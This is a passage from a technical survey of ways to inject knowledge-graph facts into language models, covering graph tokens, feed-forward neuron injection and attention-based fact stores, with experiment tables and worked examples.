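| WebQSP | With Qwen2.5 | 55.47 | 0.589 | 0.997 |

Di Francesco and colleagues call this token collapse. Each token is the average token plus a graph-specific part that is only 4% to 12% as long. The tokens are also 22 to 97 times as long as an ordinary word vector. The smoothing that makes nodes alike in deep GNNs can't be the main cause, since the vectors still differ clearly when they leave the encoder and become nearly identical only after the projector.

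### The swap test

Small differences between tokens could still matter, so Di Francesco and colleagues ran a swap test. They kept the trained weights fixed and replaced the token with the average training token, with another question's token, or with a token computed from another question's graph. The table shows the results for the default version, together with three other conditions, as percentages.

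| Condition | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
| Average token | 85.38 | 81.00 | 68.49 |
| Another question's token | 84.30 | 80.15 | 69.41 |
| Token from another graph | 84.48 | 80.25 | 69.78 |
| All zeros as the token | 3.61 | 11.30 | 10.69 |
| Original token, no verbalised graph | 66.43 | 30.20 | 41.34 |
| Trained constant instead of a graph | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |

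Because scores vary by about one point between evaluations, Di Francesco and colleagues count an effect only if it is larger than two points and statistically significant (p < 0.05). None of the nine swaps has such an effect. Replacing the token with zeros, however, ruins the model's performance, so performance depends on having a graph token there but hardly on which graph it came from.

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that the token conveys the graph. The system in that row, trained by Di Francesco and colleagues, passes a learned constant vector through the same projector, so the model gets the same token for every question. It matches or slightly beats the full method on all three benchmarks. G-Retriever's token therefore seems to work as an ordinary soft prompt, a trained vector that adapts the model to the task in general, for example by getting it to answer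 in the expected form.

This also casts doubt on the original ablation, which changed much more than the model's access to the graph. He and colleagues removed the graph encoder and replaced the graph token with soft tokens trained directly, without a projector. Di Francesco and colleagues got 52.21% on WebQSP with that set-up and 71.25% with the constant passed through a projector, though neither system encodes a graph. The second system trains 256 times as many weights, so it isn't clear how much of the 19-point difference comes from the projector itself.

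The swap test doesn't rule out a small effect. All nine swaps lowered the score slightly, and swapping the graph on WebQSP made the correct answers a little less probable. But in another training run on ExplaGraphs, swapping the token raised the score by 0.36 points.

Removing the verbalised graph lowers the score by 19 to 51 points in the default runs. The lower figure is unstable and ranged from 6 to 19 points across four ExplaGraphs training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. In a run with Qwen2.5 from a later comparison, removing the text on ExplaGraphs raised the score from 74.37% to 78.88%. In that run, swapping the graph lowered the score by 4.51 points although the tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.998, so near-identical tokens can sometimes still affect the answers. The evidence that the text is the main channel is therefore much stronger on SceneGraphs and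 WebQSP than on ExplaGraphs.

More tokens don't necessarily help. Di Francesco and colleagues also tested six configurations of three later methods, GRAG, GRETPool and GraSP, on WebQSP, with between one and 100 tokens. In every case, the cosine similarity between tokens for different questions was at least 0.998, and the tokens within one prompt were also nearly identical. With the text present, swapping in another graph changed the score by less than 0.7 points. These tests used G-Retriever's subgraphs and one training run each, so they are not full reproductions. They also don't cover GNP or GRALAN, whose tokens may be more likely to carry facts because they have no verbalised graph beside them.

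### Why the tokens collapse

One suspect is the sigmoid in the projector. For inputs near zero, σ(x) is roughly ½ + x/4, and the projector becomes approximately

t ≈ (½W₂1 + ¼W₂b₁ + b₂) + ¼W₂W₁h

where 1 is a vector of ones. The part in brackets is the same for every graph, and only the last term contains h, shrunk by a factor of four.

A sigmoid can make vectors that point in opposite directions nearly parallel. Suppose half the numbers entering the sigmoid are 0.2 and half are −0.2 for one graph, and the signs are reversed for another. The cosine between the two vectors is −1. The sigmoid turns 0.2 into about 0.55 and −0.2 into about 0.45, which raises the cosine to 0.98. Di Francesco and colleagues found the same effect in untrained projectors, which turned random vectors of length 10 into tokens with a cosine of 0.992, so tokens can be nearly parallel before training begins.

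The other possible cause is the training loss, which rewards only correct answers. If the verbalised graph already contains the answer, the loss may not fall further when the token carries the same facts. To separate the two causes, Di Francesco and colleagues varied both in experiments on ExplaGraphs. In two of the four versions, they replaced the sigmoid with GELU, which doesn't push its outputs towards one half. In two, they trained the encoder beforehand to give different graphs different vectors, then froze it.

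| Encoder | Function in the projector | Cosine of the tokens | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answer loss | Sigmoid | 0.997 | 85.56 |
| Trained on the answer loss | GELU | 0.914 | 73.29 |
| Trained beforehand and frozen | Sigmoid | 0.992 | 84.48 |
| Trained beforehand and frozen | GELU | 0.323 | 57.76 |

The collapse is prevented only when both changes are made together, but the score then drops to about the 58.8% that always giving the more common answer would achieve. This is probably because the token had been serving as a soft prompt, and a token that differs from graph to graph works poorly as one. The sigmoid does not fully explain the collapse, because GraSP's tokens also collapse and its projector uses tanh, whose outputs centre on zero.

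### A two-stage remedy and its mixed results

Di Francesco and colleagues therefore use a separate token for each job. In the first stage, they train the graph encoder without the language model. The encoder also receives the question, and it is trained to produce an output closer to the sentence vector of its own target than to the target vectors of about 2,000 other examples. The target is usually the correct answer, but ExplaGraphs has only two possible answers, too few to tell the examples apart, so its target is the verbalised graph.

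The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a GELU projector to produce the graph token, together with a separate constant token that serves as the soft prompt. The verbalised graph stays in the prompt.

They also tested whether information about a graph can be recovered from its token. On half of the test questions, they fitted a linear map from each token to the sentence vector of its verbalised graph. For each token in the other half, they ranked all the graphs by how well they matched it and recorded the rank of the correct one. The table gives the median rank, with the rank for a constant token in brackets. A lower rank means the graph is easier to recover.

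| Model and benchmark | G-Retriever score (%) | Two-stage score (%) | Cosine of two-stage tokens | Rank of the right graph | Change when the graph is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, WebQSP | 70.33 | 69.90 | 0.142 | 315 (407) | −1.97 |
| Llama 2, SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 72.50 | 0.133 | 427 (500) | −5.30 |
| Llama 2, ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 85.74 | 0.099 | 41 (139) | −1.44 |
| Qwen2.5, WebQSP | 57.13 | 65.79 | 0.200 | 349 (407) | −2.09 |
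| Qwen2.5, SceneGraphs | 76.05 | 72.65 | 0.139 | 450 (500) | −6.50 |
| Qwen2.5, ExplaGraphs | 74.37 | 83.94 | 0.103 | 62 (139) | +0.36 |

The tokens now vary in all six cases, but this doesn't guarantee that graph content can be recovered from them, that the model uses that content, or that accuracy improves. On SceneGraphs, both models depend on the graph token more than before but score lower. On ExplaGraphs, the graph is fairly easy to recover from the token, but swapping the token makes no measurable difference. Qwen2.5 still gains 9.6 points there, presumably from something other than the graph in the token.

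A model can also use tokens from which the graph is harder to recover, so recoverability is a poor guide to use. On SceneGraphs with Llama 2, the right graph ranks 248th for G-Retriever's collapsed tokens and 427th for the two-stage tokens, but the model measurably uses only the two-stage tokens. The recovery test may miss nonlinear information, and the sentence encoder cuts off the longer graphs.

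The clearest success is Qwen2.5 on WebQSP, where accuracy rises by 8.7 points and the model uses the graph token. Even here, replacing the token with one from the wrong graph removes only 2.1 of those points, so most of the gain probably comes from something other than the graph's information.

One likely source of the soft token's benefit is a guess at the answer. Because the encoder receives the question and is trained on answers, it can learn which answers usually go with which questions. Di Francesco and colleagues trained a version whose encoder received no information about the entities in the graph. With Llama 2, it scored 79.65% on SceneGraphs, well above the normal two-stage system. Swapping the graph had no measurable effect, but using the average token lowered the score by 5.75 points. The token therefore carried useful information that varied between questions, but not facts about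 the graph.

Memorisation makes this worse. The encoder identified the right target for about 90% of its training examples but only about half of the validation examples. During the second stage, the language model may learn to rely on a token that is much less accurate on new questions. When Di Francesco and colleagues used different halves of the training data for the two stages, the SceneGraphs score came within two points of that of a G-Retriever trained on one half. This suggests that the poor SceneGraphs result is partly due to the training procedure.

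They also hid 40% of the text's edges during training to make the text less reliable. When the full text was restored at test time, recomputing the graph token with node features from other graphs raised the WebQSP score by two points, even though hiding edges might be expected to force the model to use the token.

### Loud tokens and reworded instructions

Other graph-token models supply much less text. LLaGA and TEA-GLM, for example, mostly classify nodes in networks, such as by assigning subjects to papers in a citation network. LLaGA arranges a node and a sample of its neighbours in a tree of fixed shape and gives the model 111 tokens, with padding where neighbours are missing. TEA-GLM uses a GNN and produces five tokens.

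In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied "graph sink tokens" in these models, which they define as graph tokens whose internal vectors have an extremely large value in one of a few particular dimensions. These tokens tend to come early in the sequence. In LLaGA, the two strongest sink tokens were always padding, and the token for the node to be classified was never a sink.

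Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then tested the effect of removing tokens. Removing LLaGA's two strongest sink tokens lowered its accuracy on the citation network Cora from 88.4% to 88.0%, while removing two random other graph tokens lowered it to 80.5% on average. For TEA-GLM on the Arxiv network, removing the sinks did not change accuracy, but removing two others cut it from 56.7% to 44.4%. On the other two networks, TEA-GLM lost less than a percentage point whichever tokens they removed.

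Unsurprisingly, LLaGA can do without padding. Strong activations are not evidence that a model is using a graph token. Attention can also mislead, since TEA-GLM often attended more to its later tokens than to the sinks, and LLaGA attended more to padding when there were few real neighbours. Removing other tokens caused large losses, which shows that some graph tokens do carry useful information, in contrast to the results for G-Retriever.

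The model may be able to use that information only for the task it was trained on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, gave six models the same graph tokens with different instructions. In one test they reworded the request without changing the task, and in another they replaced the list of categories with one that summarised them. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over each model's own datasets.

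| Model | Original instruction | Reworded | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.29 | 81.54 | 13.52 |
| InstructGLM | 82.44 | 56.42 | Invalid output |
| GOFA | 69.98 | 68.74 | 74.56 |
| GraphGPT | 53.96 | 44.14 | 36.49 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.47 | 35.73 | 35.28 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.59 | 16.02 | 20.90 |

LLaGA handles reworded instructions but not new categories. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for the least probable category, LLaGA still gave its original answer for about 97% of the nodes it had classified correctly. It also usually named a category when the instruction was a sentence about ducks planning a concert. GOFA handled new categories well but failed the other two tests in the same way. Both models seem to have learned to perform one particular task when given the tokens, whatever the instruction.

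High scores on the "least probable" test are less informative than low scores because any output other than the original answer counts as a success. GraphTranslator scored 70.7% on this test but answered only 26.6% of the original questions correctly, so its output may just have been erratic. Training on more varied instructions improved results on those instructions but did not fully solve the problem.

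Despite these failures, the tokens carry information. LLaGA chose the correct subject out of 40 for 74% of Arxiv papers, from a prompt that contained the graph tokens and a list of categories but not the paper's title or abstract. A token that was the same for every paper could not produce this accuracy. But the tokens include an encoding of each paper's text, so much of the accuracy may come from the text and little from the links between papers. Knowledge graphs depend more on their links, so results from citation networks may not carry over to them.

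### Tracing the encoder's output to nodes

It is hard to check what an ordinary GNN has put into its output, because each layer mixes every node with its neighbours. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, replaced G-Retriever's GNN with one whose output is a sum of separate contributions from the nodes. The value for node i is

h(i) = Σ w(j,i) · f(x(j))

where x(j) is the vector of node j's text, f is a trained network, and the weight w(j,i) depends only on how far apart the two nodes are and how many others lie at the same distance. Adding up all the terms that contain f(x(j)) gives node j's exact contribution to the encoder's output. An ordinary GNN offers only estimates of this, and its attention weights are known to be unreliable ones.

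Kor Sade and colleagues tested this encoder on STaRK-Prime, a set of questions about a biomedical knowledge graph, using Llama 3.1 8B with a LoRA. With subgraphs expanded by one hop, its first answer was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 29.1% to 29.7% for three standard GNNs. With larger subgraphs, it scored 29.3%, above two of the GNNs (28.2% and 29.1%) but well below the third (34.1%).

The nodes with the highest contribution scores often had few direct links to each other. They were connected through low-scoring nodes, such as drug classes and protein families. When Kor Sade and colleagues kept only the 25 highest-scoring nodes in the context, accuracy with the larger subgraphs fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. They attribute this to the loss of the connecting nodes, but they removed every node outside the top 25, so some of the drop may come from other lost facts, including answers.

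The audit covers only the encoder. In G-Retriever, the tokens became nearly identical in the later projector, and the language model may not use whatever differences remain. A node may therefore account for a large share of the encoder's output and have no effect on the answer. The encoder's scores are also comparable to those of standard GNNs, although in the usual setting the published formula gives each node only a single number. An encoder this narrow could hardly match them if the answers depended on detailed facts in the graph token. A swap test on the same system would show whether the answers depend on those facts.

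## Graph vectors added to the feed-forward layers

In a frozen model, a graph token at the input can influence other tokens only through attention. A feed-forward layer applies an added vector to every token directly, so the vector doesn't have to compete for attention. These methods add an extra key-value pair to the layer, following Geva and colleagues' view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on language-model internals, calls each key-value pair a neuron.

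### Text facts as extra neurons

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Kformer*, did this with facts written as text. For each question, their program retrieves N short texts and turns each into a vector by averaging the embeddings of its tokens. In each chosen layer, two trained matrices convert this vector into a key and a value. The layer then computes

FFN(x) = f( x · [φk : K]ᵀ ) · [φv : V]

where φk and φv hold the new keys and values, and the colon means that the program stacks them with the layer's own rows. With 15 retrieved facts, the layer has 15 extra neurons. The activation function f acts on each neuron separately, so a token can match one fact strongly and another hardly at all. The averaging is crude, however. It ignores word order, so "robbers fear guards" and "guards fear robbers" get the same vector.

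Yao and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. For Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the facts came from a commonsense graph whose triples were rewritten as sentences. For MedQA, which contains US medical licensing questions, the facts were textbook passages. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the smaller of two RoBERTa models.

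| Where the facts go | Social IQA development | MedQA development | MedQA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts | 72.26 | 31.28 | 27.41 |
| Prompt | – | 31.76 | 29.77 |
| Attention layers | 72.10 | 31.70 | 27.37 |
| Feed-forward layers | 72.82 | 33.02 | 30.01 |

The feed-forward version beats the attention version in all three columns, but it beats text in the prompt by only 0.24 points on the MedQA test set, or about three questions if the set has 1,273. (The paper lists 12,723, which appears to be the total across the training, development and test sets.) The questions have four options, so none of these models does much better than guessing. On the Social IQA test set, injection raised accuracy from 69.26% to 71.10% with the smaller model and from 77.12% to 78.68% with the larger one.

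Accuracy peaked at 15 added facts on Social IQA and 20 on MedQA, then fell, which Yao and colleagues attribute to noise. They also examined which new neurons responded to a question about a man who has just filed for divorce. The neurons that responded most strongly included some for useful facts, such as wanting to find a new place to live, but also one for other people wanting to go for a drink. A strong response does not by itself show that a fact affected the answer, because the effect also depends on the neuron's value vector.

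*Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) describes a system called MemVP that applies the same method to images, computing a key and a value from each image feature.

### One neuron for the whole subgraph

Knowformer adds only one neuron to each layer it modifies. An extra "global" node, joined to every entity from the question and the answer options, gathers information from the subgraph. For each of the last M GNN layers, two projectors convert the global node's vector h into a key and a value for the matching transformer layer:

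k = Pk · h  and  v = Pv · h

Leaving out the activation function for the moment, the enlarged layer computes

FFN(x) = x · [K : k]ᵀ · [V : v] = x·Kᵀ·V + (x·k)v

The first term is the layer's original output. In the second, x·k is a number that measures how well the token matches the graph's key and determines how much of v the layer adds.

To see this with numbers, suppose token vectors have only two entries, and that a large first entry favours "piggybank" while a large second entry favours "repository". The layer has two neurons of its own, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). For a token x = (1, 2), the matches are 1 and 2, and the output is

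1·(0.5, 0) + 2·(0, 0.5) = (0.5, 1)

which favours repository. Now let the subgraph supply k = (0.5, 1) and v = (0.4, −0.2). The match is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the new neuron adds 2.5·(0.4, −0.2) = (1, −0.5). The total is (1.5, 0.5), which favours piggybank. With a different riddle, the layer's own keys and values would stay the same, but k and v would change.

The new term is always a multiple of v, so within one layer the graph can move every token's vector only along a single direction, by a different amount for each token. It cannot supply one fact to "bank" and another to "assets", whereas Kformer could because it has a separate neuron for each fact. Modifying M layers gives M such directions.

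The term can also be written as x multiplied by a rank-one matrix whose entries are the products of the entries of k and v. In the example, the rows of this matrix are (0.2, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.2), and multiplying x by it gives (1, −0.5), as before. Without an activation function, Knowformer's injection is thus much like a rank-one LoRA that runs beside the whole feed-forward layer, except that the GNN computes a new matrix for every question.

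### The missing activation function

The published formula for Knowformer omits the activation function f. This is probably shorthand, because without f the entire feed-forward layer would be linear, and FLAN-T5's layers are not. But the formula leaves unclear whether the new neuron has an activation function, which matters when the token and key vectors point in opposite directions.

The second token in the example is x = (1, −1). Its match with k is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The table shows the number the layer multiplies v by for each of the two tokens. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a smoother function with a similar shape.

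| Activation | First token, match 2.5 | Second token, match −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 0 |
| GELU | 2.48 | −0.15 |

Without an activation function, the second token receives −0.5·v = (−0.2, 0.1), which pushes it towards repository, the opposite of what v encodes. With ReLU, it receives nothing. An activation function therefore lets the neuron add almost nothing where the graph is irrelevant, while the linear version does so only when the match happens to be close to zero.

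FLAN-T5 adds a further complication. The documentation of T5X, a code library for the T5 family of models, notes that version 1.1 of T5 replaced ReLU with a gated layer, and FLAN-T5 has the same kind. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced this layer, which has three matrices instead of two:

FFN(x) = ( GELU(x·W) ⊗ (x·U) ) · W₂

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying entry by entry. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) splits a gated layer into neurons, each with two input vectors and one output vector. A complete extra neuron in FLAN-T5 would therefore contribute

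GELU(x·g) · (x·k) · v

and need a third vector, g, from the graph. Knowformer has projectors for only two. Its extra neuron must either be simpler than the ones around it or use one vector for both inputs. It may work perfectly well in either form, but the argument that it behaves just like the model's own memories is weaker.

### Starting from the unaltered model

Zhang and colleagues set the value projector Pv to zero before training. This makes v and the new term zero for every token and key, so FLAN-T5's output is exactly what it was before. The LoRA they train alongside it also adds nothing at first. Kformer starts both of its projections at random values, which changes its layers' outputs from the first step.

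Only one of the two projectors can start at zero. If e is the error signal at the layer's output for one token, the signals for the new vectors, again without an activation function, are

for v: (x·k)e  and  for k: (v·e)x

When v is zero, the key receives no gradient, but the value does as long as k is nonzero. The first training step therefore changes Pv but not Pk. It also leaves the GNN and the edge re-scorer unchanged, because their gradients either pass through Pv or are multiplied by v. All the parts can learn from the second step on. If both projectors started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the graph would never have any effect.

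After training, the program reuses the projectors, the GNN, the re-scorer and the LoRA for every question, but it can discard the retrieved facts, held in k and v, after each answer.

### A subgraph in 200 numbers

The global node's vector has only 200 entries. According to the model settings published on Hugging Face, FLAN-T5 XL uses token vectors of 2,048 numbers and has 5,120 neurons in each feed-forward layer, while the XXL model uses 4,096 and 10,240. The projectors therefore expand the 200 numbers into a key and a value that are each as long as a token vector, for a total of 4,096 numbers in XL and 8,192 in XXL. This expansion adds no information about the graph.

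For a subgraph of 200 nodes, the size used in the noise test, the vector has about one number per node, so it can't hold a full description of each node, let alone the relations between them. Several GNN layers provide more vectors, but these are successive states of the same node, so much of their content probably overlaps.

Answering multiple-choice questions may not require a full description. Choosing one of five options takes less than three bits of information, which 200 numbers can easily carry. Like the two-stage encoder of Di Francesco and colleagues, the GNN could therefore learn to pass on a likely answer instead of facts, and high accuracy would not show which it was passing on.

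For open questions, the vector would have to identify one entity among thousands, so its small size would probably matter more. Kformer's separate neurons would avoid this limit, but they require a key and a value for every fact.

### Injection compared with a soft prompt

On the RiddleSense test set, FLAN-T5 XL scored 72.94% with LoRA and no injection. Supplying the graph as a soft prompt raised the score to 76.30%, and injecting it into the feed-forward layers raised the score to 78.43%. These scores correspond to about 372, 389 and 400 correct answers out of 510.

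The gap of 28 questions between the first and last versions is unlikely to be chance alone. The gap of 11 between the soft prompt and the feed-forward layers is much weaker evidence of a real difference. If, for example, only one of the two versions was right on 60 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about eight questions. The feed-forward version has a pair of projectors at each modified layer, so it may do better because it has more trained weights or because the graph vectors enter the model at more places, rather than because feed-forward layers are the natural place for facts.

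The larger model's results make it harder to tell which part of the method matters. The scores below are again for the RiddleSense test set.

| Version | XL (3 billion) | XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no graph | 72.94 | 74.90 |
| Injection without edge scores | 73.73 | 79.61 |
| Injection with soft edge scores | 78.43 | 80.98 |

The total gains are similar, at 5.5 points for the smaller model and 6.1 for the larger. But in the smaller model, injection alone contributes only 0.8 points and the edge scores add 4.7, while in the larger model injection contributes 4.7 and the edge scores add 1.4. Perhaps the larger model is less affected by noise in the graph vector. The split may also depend heavily on the training run, in which case neither result reliably shows how much injection contributes by itself.

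### Which layers to modify

Smoothing may not be the only reason Zhang and colleagues advise using about five layers. If M rises with the depth of the GNN, a deeper GNN also adds an extra neuron to more transformer layers. Varying M while keeping the GNN the same would separate the two effects.

Yao and colleagues varied the position by adding facts to different groups of RoBERTa's 12 layers. The top three layers worked best on Social IQA. Adding facts to layers 7 to 9 lowered that score slightly, to 72.10%, but gave the best result on the MedQA test set, at 30.32%. Using all 12 layers scored 28.27% on MedQA, less than using only the top three. Yao and colleagues recommend the top layers, but the differences on Social IQA are under one point and the best position changes with the task.

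### A gate for facts the model lacks

Knowformer adds its neuron for every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without it. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this with a gate in *InfuserKI*. Their method is a stored injection, since training writes the facts into small added networks called adapters and the program doesn't retrieve a subgraph when it answers a question.

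The base model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Beside the feed-forward layer in each of its last 30 layers sits an adapter, which shrinks the token's vector to 10 numbers, applies an activation function and expands the result again. This amounts to ten extra neurons per layer, whose keys and values are fixed after training. Each adapter also receives the output of the one before it. The combined output is

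r · Adapter(x) + FFN(x)

where r, the gate, is a number between 0 and 1. A small network computes it from the average of the vectors entering the feed-forward layer, so all the tokens in the input share the same r.

To train the gate, Wang and colleagues first turned each triple into a four-option multiple-choice question. They labelled a fact "known" if Llama 2 answered correctly and "unknown" otherwise. The gate learned to output 0 for known facts and 1 for unknown ones from a balanced sample of both. They then trained the adapters on questions about the unknown facts and on the additional task of identifying the relation between two entities.

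The table shows results for 2,500 triples from UMLS, a medical knowledge graph. "Learned" is the share of unknown facts that the trained model gets right, and "retained" is the share of known facts it still gets right. The last column is an F1 score on question wordings that were not in the training data. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the base model in less memory, and prefix tuning trains soft vectors.

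| Method | Learned | Retained | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| QLoRA | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| InfuserKI | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| InfuserKI without the gate | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| InfuserKI, gate not trained beforehand | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The gate reduces forgetting from 8% to 1% of the known facts. Even without it, the adapters retain much more than LoRA does, so the gate accounts for less than half of the 19-point advantage. In the last row, the gate lacks its special training and still protects most of the known facts, but the model learns fewer new ones. Recognising unknown facts therefore seems to help the adapters switch on when they are needed at least as much as it helps them stay off when they are not.

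With 25,000 UMLS triples, the method's rates of learning and retention were again both 0.99. With 2,900 triples from a graph about films, they were 0.99 and 0.96. Retention on the film triples was 0.80 for LoRA and 0.90 for QLoRA.

"Retained" here covers only facts from the same graph, asked in the same multiple-choice form, so it doesn't show whether the model has become worse at anything else. The "known" labels are also noisy. Before training, Llama 2 had an F1 score of 0.41 on one of the question wordings, and random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a fair number of the "known" facts may have been lucky guesses.

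The gains on other tasks may also not come from the injected facts themselves. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, Llama 2 scored 0.38 and InfuserKI scored 0.58 after learning 2,500 triples. With ten times as many triples, it still scored 0.58. Wang and colleagues suggest that training mainly stimulates the model's existing medical knowledge, and that few of the injected facts overlap with the questions. If so, training on almost any medical questions of this type could probably produce much of the benefit.

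In a further test on UMLS, InfuserKI scored 0.66, compared with 0.42 for Llama 2 with retrieved statements in its prompt and 0.40 for Llama 2 alone. Only InfuserKI had been trained on the question format, so this isn't a fair comparison between injection and putting text in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also found that adapters in the lower layers learned more facts than adapters in the upper ones, whereas Kformer worked best in the top layers. Kformer receives its facts with each question, but InfuserKI has to store them in its adapters, and it may need more layers after the adapters to process the facts it retrieves.

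### Re-injection when the model is uncertain

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that models with graph tokens at the input pay less attention to those tokens as they generate more text. Their method, *LoReC*, therefore puts the same tokens into the feed-forward layers when the model is uncertain about the next word. This uncertainty signal needs no training.

To measure uncertainty, the program converts a token's vector at each layer into probabilities for the next word and computes their entropy:

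H = −( Σ p·log p ) / log N

where the sum runs over the N most likely words. The result is 1 if they are all equally likely and 0 if one is certain. With two candidates at 90% and 10%, H is 0.47, and with 70% and 30% it is 0.88. Zhan and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75, so only the second case would trigger an injection.

The injected term treats each graph token g as both a key and a value, and the program mixes it with the layer's ordinary output:

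(1 − α) · FFN(x) + α · Σ f(x·g)g

With α at 0.25, the layer keeps three quarters of its own output. The injection can happen in layers 8 to 16, but the published pseudocode applies it only at the first layer where the entropy passes the threshold. On the Arxiv citation network, α values from 0.15 to 0.35 improved performance and higher values reduced it.

Reusing the input tokens avoids training new projectors, but it assumes that vectors made for the input can be compared directly with vectors halfway through the model. The size of the tokens also matters because g appears twice, so a well-matched token with ten times the norm contributes about a hundred times as much. If the tokens are nearly the same for every graph, as Di Francesco and colleagues found for G-Retriever, re-injecting them would add much the same vector every time. Zhan and colleagues report no control with random vectors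 or with tokens from another graph, so it is hard to know how much the content of the tokens matters.

LoReC was tested on classifying nodes in citation and product networks, not on knowledge graphs. It improved the accuracy of GraphGPT, a model that uses graph tokens, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The largest gain was with GraphPrompter, another graph-token model, built on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. GraphPrompter's accuracy on the citation network Citeseer rose from 66.52% to 71.64%, compared with 65.91% for Qwen3 with text alone. Its accuracy on Cora, another citation network, did not improve.

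These figures are for the full method, which also increases attention to the graph tokens and adjusts the final word probabilities by comparing them with predictions made without the graph or with an altered one. On Arxiv, each of the three steps helped when used alone, but the gain on Citeseer can't be credited specifically to re-injection. The full method raised the time per generated token from 45 to 83 milliseconds and memory use from 18 to 28 gigabytes.

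Uncertainty is an imperfect sign that a model lacks a fact. If a model were confident in a wrong answer, such as "repository" for the riddle, its entropy would be low and LoReC would not intervene. InfuserKI's gate learns from whether the model's answers were right or wrong, so it can in principle detect confident mistakes, but it needs labelled examples to do so.

*Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (2026) applies a similar uncertainty test to text. It stores collections of documents in separate expert modules and activates the relevant ones when the base model seems to lack the knowledge. The modules connect only to the last feed-forward layer. Because no attention layer follows it, the model can switch on a module without recomputing the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. However, no later layer can combine what the module adds with the rest of the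 question.

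## Graph facts read through attention or added between layers

Knowformer compresses the whole subgraph into a single vector per layer before the language model uses it. If each triple instead has its own key and value, every token in the question can attend more to the triples that match it. Triples suit this well because the subject and relation can serve as the key and the object as the value.

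### One key and one value per triple

*KBLaM* splits each triple into two strings. For (piggybank, purpose, saving coins), the key string is "the purpose of piggybank" and the value string is "saving coins". A pre-trained sentence encoder turns each string into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Trained matrices called linear adapters then convert the two vectors into a key and a value for each of the 32 attention layers in Llama 3 8B, the language model used in the experiments.

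In each layer, a prompt token produces the output

y = ( Σ exp(q̃·k̃ₘ/√d)·ṽₘ + Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)·vᵢ ) / ( Σ exp(q̃·k̃ₘ/√d) + Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) )

The sums over m cover the facts, and the sums over i cover the token itself and the prompt tokens before it. The query q̃ comes from an extra trained matrix, which starts as a copy of the layer's own query matrix. The rest of the model stays frozen.

The facts have keys and values but no queries, so they cannot attend to one another or to the prompt. Their order makes no difference, and correcting a triple requires recomputing only its own key and value. With ordinary text, changing one fact also changes the internal vectors of everything after it.

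Suppose the question is "What is the purpose of a piggybank?" and the model has three facts. The token doing the lookup can attend to only two prompt tokens, which keeps the example short.

| Item | Scaled score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of piggybank: saving coins | 3 | 20.09 | 0.730 |
| The purpose of bank vault: storing valuables | 1 | 2.72 | 0.099 |
| The location of pig: farm | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
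| First prompt token | 1 | 2.72 | 0.099 |
| Second prompt token | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
| Total | | 27.52 | 1.000 |

The output is 73% the value vector for "saving coins", with small amounts of the other four. The later layers then have to turn this mixture into words.

### Cost and crowding

With N prompt tokens and M facts, each prompt token needs at most M + N comparisons, so a layer makes about N(M + N). Writing each fact as T tokens of text instead gives a prompt of TM + N tokens that attend to one another, which takes about (TM + N)² comparisons. For a 20-token question and 10,000 facts of 10 tokens each, the first method makes about 200,000 comparisons per layer and the second about 10 billion. Doubling the number of facts roughly doubles the first number and quadruples the second. The feed-forward layers also do less computation in the first method, since they process only the 20 prompt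 tokens.

*KBLaM* fits more than 10,000 triples on one 80-gigabyte graphics card, while the same model ran out of memory with more than 200 triples written as text in the prompt. Compared with a more realistic prompt of five retrieved triples, KBLaM with 512 triples used about the same amount of memory and generated text faster.

Another problem is that many irrelevant facts can together take most of the attention weight. If the example had 9,999 irrelevant facts that all scored 0, their exponentials would add up to 9,999. The matching fact's weight would fall from 73% to 0.2%, and the two prompt tokens would share 0.04%. To keep more weight on the question, KBLaM multiplies all the facts' exponentials by 100/M, where 100 is the largest number of facts used in training. This raises the prompt's share to 3.6%, but the matching fact stays at 0.2% because the correction scales all facts equally.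 To get half of the facts' total weight, the right fact must score about 4.6 above the others when there are 100 facts and about 9.2 above when there are 10,000.

### KBLaM's accuracy and refusals

KBLaM trained its adapters on invented facts because the adapters need to learn to convert sentence vectors into keys and values, not to memorize the facts themselves. GPT generated about 135,000 triples giving the description, objectives and purpose of made-up things, with values that can't be guessed from the names. Each training example contained 10 to 100 triples, and training took one or two days on a single graphics card.

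The model's answers on invented triples held out from training were about as close to the reference answers as when it had the facts in its prompt. Its answers on triples extracted from the emails of the energy company Enron were worse, but still better than with no facts. The sentence vectors preserve the gist of a text but can lose its wording, so the developers warn that exact names and numbers may be lost. This seriously limits the method for many knowledge graphs, whose objects are often names and dates.

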